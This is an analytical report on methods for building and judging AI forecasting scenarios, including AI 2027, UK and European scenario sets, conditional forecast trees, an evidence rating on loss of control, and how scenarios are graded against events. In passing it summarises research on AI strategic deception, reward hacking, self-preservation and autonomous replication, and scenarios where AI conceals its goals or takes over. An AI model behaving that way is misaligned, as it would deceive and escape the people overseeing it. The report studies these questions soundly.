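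A reader of the launch post for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that the story assumes politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028, but does not consider that the American government might then take over the AI companies. The same reader noticed a footnote that had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude", presumably meaning 200 times.

Vague plans do not allow such corrections. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and would like to see competing scenarios. Until equally detailed rivals exist, the fact that critics have found more mistakes in AI 2040 does not show that it is worse.

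### Choosing a few futures out of hundreds

The British AI scenarios came from a more mechanical process. In 2023 GO-Science chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Officials compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

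Voters chose the five futures for their diversity, not their likelihood, so readers should not assume each has a one-in-five chance.

For the June 2026 version, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and rewrote every scenario. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates in "Take-Off", where AI systems also conceal goals of their own.

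Readers can use the scores to see which futures are missing. Even the lowest capability score describes AI systems substantially better than today's, so no scenario covers a complete halt in progress. GO-Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will lead to wider use, so they leave out a future in which AI is highly capable but laws and public distrust keep it out of most workplaces.

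*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. The team began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. There are 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers to these questions. The team discarded some and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which it revised after experts commented.

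Ruling out a single pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought these futures unlikely. A reader who sees only the finished scenarios might wrongly conclude that freely available models almost always lead to disaster.

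Readers can find this choice and some mistakes because the centre explained its method. For example, the list of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but the explanation of a rule for discarding combinations defines it as at least one year. It is unclear which definition the team used.

Readers can also see that the scenarios are not fully independent of AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who commented on them, and the centre generally used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. If both projects expect rapid growth in computing power, they agree partly because they share an estimate.

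The centre considered giving likelihoods but decided policymakers should focus on understanding each possibility. Millett's objection to leaving out probabilities applies here too, because readers will probably favour some scenarios anyway.

### Questions that events can answer

Someone who reads a set of scenarios may still not know which early events should change their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to identify such events. Its researchers asked AI experts and skilled forecasters which events would most change their estimate of a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into precise questions with deadlines. Forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely the distant outcome would be if the event did or didn't happen.

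For the village, the distant outcome might be that the bakery closes by 2031, and a forecaster might give that a 20% chance. Here are two questions that events would answer sooner:

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance of the event | Chance of closure if it happens | Chance of closure if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approves the supermarket | 30% | 48% | 8% |
| The price of flour rises by a tenth | 33% | 22% | 19% |

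The numbers in each row have to agree with the original 20%. In the first row, 30% × 48% + 70% × 8% = 20%. If the total were 35%, a reader could spot the forecaster's mistake without knowing anything about bakeries.

The table also shows that the council's decision is the question to watch. It would move the estimate up by 28 percentage points or down by 12, about 17 points on average, while the news about flour would move it by little more than one point. In the institute's study, a small group of skilled forecasters judged the questions from the interviews considerably more informative about extinction risk, on average, than popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites.

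Readers can eventually check the forecasts for the early questions against events, but this does not test the whole tree. If the council approves the supermarket, nobody will learn whether 8% was the right estimate for the bakery without it. A forecaster could also predict every early event correctly and still be wrong about how those events affect the risk of extinction. A tree also gives probabilities without much explanation, so readers may need a story to understand why the supermarket matters.

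### Rating the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examine the evidence that AI systems have the properties they would need to escape human control. They took eight properties from earlier arguments about this danger and chose 19 studies that had tested for them in systems available up to mid-2025. The paper does not predict dates or tell a story.

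Three of the authors separately judged whether each study measured the right property, covered it fully, and would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study was insufficient on any of these three points, its evidence was "speculative". If most of its ratings called for caution, its evidence was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found. A study with mostly reasonable ratings could earn "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The team then combined the studies for each property:

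| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception (misleading people to achieve a goal) | Weakly plausible | Several demonstrations, but in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it, while two others found evidence for it |
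| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | Speculative | Two studies disagree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing a wrong goal learned in training | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |

A reader who disagrees with a verdict can see which rule or rating produced it. The verdict on situational awareness is especially sensitive to the scoring. It changes to "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could change to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

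Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", and stress that the label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Many readers will probably still take it to mean "unlikely", since participants in Derbyshire and colleagues' experiment treated "plausible" and "probable" as much the same.

Readers will learn more from the eight separate verdicts than from the overall label. The researchers call the eight properties necessary contributors to loss of control, but they do not combine the verdicts, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. If all eight are necessary, the evidence against situational awareness is also evidence against loss of control, but if some are not, a weak verdict on one of those matters less.

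The evidence could remain weak even if the danger were real, because testing the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions might be irresponsible. No study scored well on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. The systems studied are also well over a year old, and the researchers warn that such assessments may always lag behind the most capable AI.

The choice of studies may have had the opposite effect, because the researchers selected them partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments that find nothing. They argue that this makes their cautious verdict more convincing, since even a selection that favoured alarming results supported no more than "weakly plausible".

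### What each format shows and hides

| Format | What readers can check | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Single detailed story | Dates, quantities, and whether each step follows from the last | How likely each step is, and other routes to the same outcome |
| Contrasting futures | The uncertainties, and the rules for discarding combinations | How likely each future is, and what the discarded futures were like |
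| Conditional tree | Whether the probabilities agree with each other, and later whether the early events happened | Why one event affects another, and events nobody asked about |
| Evidence rating | The studies, the scores and the rules for combining them | How the parts work together, and what newer systems can do |

The differences between formats are clearest when they cover the same development, such as AI speeding up AI research. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's research fifty times faster in 2027. Readers can check that number against events, but the story gives no probability for it. The Centre for Future Generations asks only whether AI could speed up research at least threefold, and includes futures with either answer. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, AI speeds up AI research by 2030 without fully automating it. A conditional tree could turn any of these into a question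 with a deadline and show how much the answer should change someone's estimate of the risk. Uuk and colleagues do not rate the evidence for this step, because none of their eight properties covers automated research.

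## How accurate have detailed AI scenarios been?

Few detailed AI scenarios are old enough to check, but the best-known ones have done fairly well so far. AI 2027 described most of 2025 correctly, although many of its numbers assumed faster progress than occurred. Such assessments depend on grading choices that readers rarely see. They also cover mostly ordinary developments, such as better test scores and higher revenue, because the scenarios have people losing control of AI only in later years.

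### Turning a story into gradable claims

A grader starts by looking for statements that could turn out false. "The bakery will struggle" fits almost any outcome, while "the bakery's sales will fall by a quarter by June" does not. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in which vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

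Some details of AI 2027 are still unclear. A reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog when the fictional Agent-0 and Agent-1 were released, because the scenario's website and a widely shared graph seemed to give different dates.

Even an exact prediction leaves the grader with choices. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The top score was actually 74.5%. Here are four ways to grade that prediction:

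| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How close was the real score to the predicted one? | It was 88% as high |
| How much of the predicted rise happened? | 2.5 of 13 points, or 19% |
| When did a system reach 85%? | Not in 2025, when the best score was about 81% |
| Did the scenario beat a forecast of no change? | No, it missed by 10.5 points instead of 2.5 |

The 88% figure is the least informative of these answers because it counts progress that had already happened in the scenario's favor. Comparing the scenario with a simple rival forecast is more useful, but the comparison needs to cover more than one question. For example, a forecast of no change would have been very wrong about AI companies' revenue.

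### How AI 2027 did in 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario with others, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each measure had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Overall, they put real progress at about 65% of that pace.

The prediction for SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June as predicted, although its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph they had shared. Readers who relied on the graph have good reason to use the lower figure.

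The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averages across categories, such as benchmarks or revenue, ranged from 58% to 66%. Pooling the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project explains that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so pooling gives that subject nearly half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages because they are less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

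That is a sensible reason, but the choice has large consequences. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. If the whole story ran at a constant slower pace, dividing those months by the pace would give new dates:

| Average used | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
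| Lowest category average | 58% | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Authors' overall estimate | 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The same 15 predictions can therefore give arrival dates for superintelligence that are more than a year apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted this arithmetic because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added that the pace was about 75%, based on newer data.

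### The dispute over the most important measure

The largest disagreement is about "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the development of AI software. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and had scored only 17%. Test scores and data centres had done better but seemed less closely related to what AI can do in the real world.

Kokotajlo replied that the low score came mostly from a change in the starting estimate. To use invented figures, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, but it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The scenario would have predicted the size of the rise correctly, at 0.3. But a grader who kept the original starting point of 1.3 would measure a rise of only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.3. The starting estimate was still wrong, but correcting it moves the scenario's events later without necessarily changing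 how quickly they follow one another.

In the same discussion, Lifland described progress as "17% slower" than predicted. That would be 83% of the predicted pace, a far better result than 17% of it. Even people who had read the grading closely could easily misunderstand this score.

### Grading the rest of the story

Many claims in AI 2027 are qualitative, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of these to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They admitted that some were easy to get right. For example, the scenario's leading company has a written specification of how its AI should behave, and real companies already had such documents.

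The assessment also recorded misses. The story had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, but the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, so the MIRI author who expected a closer race was right. The assessment's authors were unsure how to count the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The story predicted no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them, and users had partly provoked this one.

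*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and put progress "roughly one month behind the scenario". The scenario began in April, so if five months of predicted progress took six, the pace was about 83% of that predicted. Although a one-month delay sounds milder, this is close to the median of the scenario authors' individual grades.

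In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating AI 2027 as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was about a four in five chance of slower progress. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace therefore counts against its dates, but it is much weaker evidence against what its authors believed.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

During 2025, the AI 2027 team moved its forecasts to later dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as a sign that policy had been built on a mistake, and wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, was not coming in 2027.

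Then the forecasts started moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August, but the group made a much larger one less than three months later.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this acceleration had come five months earlier than in AI 2027.

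All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They consider this milestone reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

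This is awkward for the group's own record, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group treats the result as a sign that the model was wrong, although an unlikely result doesn't prove that. The group now has several other calculations, which mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They are not independent confirmation, because some rely on METR's estimate and another on Anthropic's own figures.

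### How strong is the evidence of acceleration?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

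A second sign of faster progress came from OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code. Their log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

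Both findings could have explanations other than AI speeding up its own development. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they were not good enough yet. The likely cause was a new way of training models to reason, and Anthropic's later speed-up might be a delayed effect of the same change.

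gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes a similar argument about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described one new model as the result of two years of research arriving together. On this view, the sudden improvement in log-perplexity comes largely from ordinary human work that had been held up.

These explanations imply a jump followed by steadier progress. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. The evidence covers too short a period to show which is happening, and METR's estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration is tentative. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that events have refuted AI 2027, but a five-month lead on one measure does not mean that the whole scenario is five months ahead.

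### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo already had a good reputation when he wrote AI 2027. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten said that someone who didn't notice the publication date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

That is high praise for a forecast written before ChatGPT, but it comes from someone who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. It is also an overall impression rather than a count of correct and incorrect predictions. People who know what happened will quickly recognise the correct predictions and may read vague passages generously. Kokotajlo has acknowledged one miss, saying that AI propaganda had been less effective than he feared.

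Selection also makes it hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose 100 people had each written an AI scenario in 2021, and each scenario had a 5% chance of looking impressive four years later through luck alone. We would expect five to look impressive, and people would still be discussing those five. Nobody has a full list of the scenarios from that year, so we cannot tell how much luck to allow for.

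AI 2027 is a better test because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions, so its fame didn't depend on their accuracy. It is also a harder test. Kokotajlo has said that the earlier story mostly described business-as-usual growth in AI, while AI 2027 describes about two years of such growth and then an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He thought it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as its predecessor did in 2025.

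### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Two years later, the creator of a website that tracks its predictions graded eight of them:

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
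| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the recent rate | On track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Freely available models fall behind, giving the United States a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion begins between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
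| Superintelligence gives someone a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Aschenbrenner therefore gets three out of four if we count only the clear verdicts, or three out of eight if we count everything. The list leaves out AI revenue, which was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. Counting that as a miss lowers his score on the clear verdicts to three out of five.

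The one "wrong" verdict is also disputable. Freely available models had not faded, since they were only three to six months behind the best ones. But the best models were still proprietary, and one reader thought this gave their owners a real advantage. The grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it, and said in advance that the verdict would change if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. This condition makes it harder to adjust the grade later to suit a preferred conclusion.

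### The 2025 forecasting survey

A survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions before the results are known. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed their answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

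| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

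The forecasters did well at predicting results on most tests of AI ability, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

AI revenue grew faster than these forecasters expected and slightly faster than in AI 2027, but more slowly than Aschenbrenner had sketched. An observer could therefore use it to argue that AI enthusiasts are too cautious or too optimistic, depending on which prediction they chose for comparison.

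Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. All three ratings rose. On the Brier scale described earlier, these forecasts average about 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 from always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to measure calibration, but the results show that people who forecast benchmarks well don't necessarily forecast dangers well.

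### What early success says about later steps

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse in the survey than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of results therefore did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

A scenario's early predictions can come true without lending much support to its central theory, because existing trends often make the same outcomes likely. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the theory that AI will soon speed up its own development enormously. If the theory is right, there is an 80% chance that test scores and revenue will rise as the scenario predicts. If it is wrong, there is still a 70% chance that they will, because of existing trends. When the predictions come true, the theory's probability rises only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.63), or about 11%.

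METR's finding could be stronger evidence. If a doubling of Anthropic's pace had a 60% chance under the theory and a 15% chance without it, the same reader's confidence in the theory should rise from 10% to about 31%. But if nostalgebraist is right that new training methods often produce such jumps, the chance without the theory might be 40%, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 14%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how surprising the speedup would be without help from AI, rather than whether it happened.

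Second Thoughts argued that forecasts of an explosion and forecasts of slower change differ little until AI is already very advanced. Lifland expects useful evidence before then but agrees there may be no obvious proof. One commenter described AI 2027 as two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and said that being right about the first does not imply being right about the second.

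One objection to the leap is that faster research will not help much without more computers for experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast would make AI improve about five times as fast, even with no extra computing power. Their calculation does not show whether researchers can find improvements that quickly without more experiments, and neither does OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

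A takeover also requires AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours, hide those goals from the people testing them, and have the means to win. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about all of these. The experiments that Uuk and colleagues rated bear more directly on these steps than the grades for predictions about 2025 do, though many of the experiments are weak.

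Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in looking accurate when they graded their own predictions, but their methods make this less of a concern. They chose an average that lowered their grade and kept a starting estimate that hurt their score for uplift. They also published a spreadsheet of their predictions and results, so readers who distrust their choices can weight the predictions differently. They cannot yet grade predictions about events that have not happened.

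## Which features of a text show that a scenario is well grounded?

Most AI scenarios are too recent to check against events, so readers have to judge them largely by the text. Researchers have compared the wording of forecasters' short explanations with the forecasters' accuracy, but they lack similar evidence on full-length scenarios. In the short explanations, the best signs of accuracy are comparisons with similar past cases and serious attention to opposing arguments. Both are modest signs, and writers can imitate them.

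### What accurate forecasters write

People in forecasting tournaments often explain their estimates in a few sentences. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can look for wording that accurate forecasters use more often than inaccurate ones do.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) analyzes 55,099 forecasts with written explanations, made by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. It ranks the people by accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty, and compares the top 500 with the bottom 500. The top group wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47 for the bottom group. They also used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, wrote more about the past and used less emotional language.

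Good forecasters expressed more uncertainty too. One of the researchers' computer models associated phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" with good forecasters, and "there will be" and "will continue to" with poor ones.

Models that saw only the text could tell the top group from the bottom group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model's accuracy fell to 65% when the researchers compared the top and bottom 1,000, which brought in many people of middling skill. Even when the models ranked people by only the first explanation each had written, 64 to 67 of their top 100 belonged to the more accurate half. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast did slightly worse, with 62 of the top 100, and could be done only after the outcome was known.

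Uncertain wording turned out to be an unreliable sign. Zong and colleagues also examined notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings, and compared each analyst's most accurate forecasts with their least accurate. This time the accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. The two results can both be right, because a good forecaster may hedge more than a poor one in general but less when the evidence is strong. Someone reading a single scenario by an unknown author cannot tell which pattern applies, so they can't judge the scenario by how much it hedges.

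Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked at habits of reasoning as well as wording. In one of their examples, forecasters considered a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned from Kim Jong Un's wish for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a group of similar cases from which a forecaster can estimate a base rate.

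The researchers also measured how people handled conflicting considerations. Writers who score high on "dialectical complexity" take competing views seriously and use more "howevers", while those who score high on "elaborative complexity" give many reasons for their own view and use more "moreovers".

In a 2019 tournament with 485 forecasters, accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity and at 0.18 with the use of comparison classes. Both were better signs of accuracy than length (0.12), but elaborative complexity (0.11) was not. In an earlier tournament, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. Tentative wording was again an unreliable sign, with a correlation of 0.17 in the 2019 tournament and 0.03 in the earlier one.

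These relationships are weak. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.32 means that, of two forecasters, the one who uses more comparison classes will be the more accurate about 60% of the time. The correlations also use each person's average over at least ten explanations, so a single text would be a weaker guide to accuracy.

Forecasters' written explanations were a better guide to their accuracy than their reports of their own methods. In one year, forecasters ticked a box to report whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for a computer analysis of their explanations. An author's claim to have "considered the historical record" is therefore much weaker evidence that a scenario is well grounded than historical evidence in the text.

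### From short explanations to long scenarios

The explanations in the 2019 tournament averaged 73 words, and the questions stayed open for about three months. A published AI scenario may be tens of thousands of words long and cover a decade. Its author may also want to persuade people, whereas the tournaments rewarded only accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues recommend testing the same features in political debates, media commentary and official intelligence estimates before assuming they work there.

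In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) propose a set of indications for judging whether a scenario is sufficiently plausible, meaning that it holds enough evidence to be considered "occurrable". For the bakery story, one might look for a similar village where a supermarket opened and the bakery closed. Such a case would show that the story could happen, but one case would be weak evidence of how often it does.

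Wiek and colleagues illustrate their indications with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona, which shows that planners can apply them to a real project. The example does not establish whether scenarios with more of the indications turn out to be more accurate, or whether readers who use the indications make better judgments.

A strict demand for such evidence could also exclude new dangers. *Understanding "plausibility"* distinguishes between using plausibility to limit which scenarios people consider and using it to help them anticipate new possibilities. Asking for precedents for the steps in a scenario, but not for its outcome, allows both uses.

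### What to look for in a scenario

The use of base rates is the best-supported sign that a scenario is well grounded. The evidence includes the correlations above and the Good Judgment Project's probability training, which made people more accurate by teaching them, among other things, to start from comparable past cases. An AI scenario rarely has a base rate for its ending, but it can have them for its steps, such as how long power stations take to build or how often companies delay a product after a failed safety test.

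The reader should also ask why the author chose a given comparison. Suppose 20 of 100 village bakeries closed within five years, and 12 of those closures were in the 20 villages where a supermarket had opened nearby. The base rate is then 20% for all villages and 60% for villages near a new supermarket. An author who gives only one of these figures leaves out a large part of the argument.

Readers can look for dialectical complexity in how a scenario treats resistance. Sensible opponents, delays and alternative branches show that the author has thought about what could go differently. The use of "however" predicts accuracy in short explanations, but nobody has established that these features do the same in scenarios. Some of this can be checked without expert knowledge. For example, if a company in the story discovers that its AI system has lied to it, readers can ask what the company's lawyers,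 staff and customers would do next.

Where a scenario's branches separate matters more than how many there are, because branches are less useful when they share the same doubtful assumption. A story about a bakery may have a happy ending and a sad one, but assume in both that the supermarket opens. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) lists neglecting relevant possibilities and oversimplifying the range of possibilities among the typical mistakes.

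The other features are supported more by argument than by data. Support for each causal step is part of what "rigorous" means in this report, so it is a direct sign of rigour, whether or not rigorous scenarios come true more often. Checking every step of a long scenario would take days, but a reader with an hour can check the source for the step on which most of the story depends. For example, a source showing that supermarkets reduce bakeries' sales supports the claim that a bakery will lose trade, but not the claim that it will close.

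A related sign is that a scenario explains its steps in similar depth. Suppose an author spends forty pages on the supply of computer chips and one paragraph on how an AI system escapes its owners' control. Most readers would have accepted the chip claims after two pages, but they doubt the escape. Marcus and Kaveh both made this kind of complaint about AI scenarios. Uneven depth isn't always a fault, because a step that nobody disputes needs little space, but it is a warning sign when the more surprising claims get less explanation.

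A dated claim is most useful when rival theories predict something different. Almost everyone expects AI companies to earn more in 2027 than in 2026, but far fewer expect AI to let one company develop new models five times as fast by a given month.

Stated probabilities make an author's meaning clear and can expose contradictions, but they may be unfounded. Betz warns against quantifying uncertainty illegitimately. If the evidence cannot distinguish a 5% chance from a 40% chance, an author who writes "12%" claims knowledge nobody has, and giving the range would be more honest.

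Disclosed revisions let readers see what changed the author's mind. A revision that weakens the author's case is more reassuring than one that strengthens it, since the author had less reason to want it. But a long list of corrections may reflect careless work as well as honesty, and an author who has never published a correction may have had no critics.

### Signs that mislead

Vividness is the most familiar misleading sign. The experiments on added detail and absorption suggest that it can make a story more convincing without adding evidence. Zong and colleagues found that their best forecasters wrote in more neutral language, which is a reason not to treat strong emotion as a sign of insight. A vivid passage can still have good evidence behind it, so the reader should look for that evidence and not simply mark it down for style.

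A story in which every event supports the next and nobody raises an objection is pleasant to read, but it can also mislead. Karvetski and colleagues found that reinforcing reasons predicted accuracy no better than length did, and the best forecasters in Zong and colleagues' study wrote text that was harder to read. Difficulty isn't a sign of quality either, since difficult writing can hide that a claim is meaningless.

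Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this with 200 people who had postgraduate degrees. Each read summaries of two published papers, one on how a group of islanders shared food and the other on how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the summaries, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and gave an equation for "sequential effects", which neither summary mentioned.

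Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the summary with the meaningless equation 4.7 points more than the other one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The advantage depended on their field:

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the summary with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
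| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Experience of reading research did not protect people, since those who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100. Knowledge of mathematics may have protected the first group, but Eriksson did not test this directly. In a 2008 study that he describes, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of human behaviour more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

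The mathematics in an AI scenario is usually relevant, which makes it harder to judge than Eriksson's equation. A reader may understand the formula for a growth curve and still not know whether the author had good reasons for choosing it. Most people who saw the AI 2027 team's misleading graph were in this position.

Precise numbers can be a good or a bad sign. The best forecasters used more numbers, but often a number only makes a scenario seem realistic, as in "the system escaped in 4.2 seconds". Readers can ask where the number came from and whether the argument would change if it were ten times larger. If the argument would be the same with 42 seconds, the number is there for effect.

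Credentials are a fair reason to start reading a scenario, but they can influence readers too much. Eriksson cites earlier studies in which the prestige of authors and their institutions affected how reviewers judged research. A public record of scored forecasts is better evidence than a job title, although someone who forecasts election results or test scores well may not do as well with the behaviour of future AI systems.

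### How a writer can imitate rigour

Authors who know which features readers take as signs of rigor can add them to a poorly grounded scenario. They can cite a source that supports a related claim instead of the one that matters, include alternative endings that nobody would take seriously, attach dates to predictions that were almost certain to come true, and admit trivial mistakes. A language model can do all of this for a baseless story in seconds.

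This can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. In the last year of the forecasting tournament, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, which began with comparison classes, rather than on accuracy. Trained teams judged this way wrote 73 words on average, compared with 54 for ordinary trained teams, but were no more accurate.

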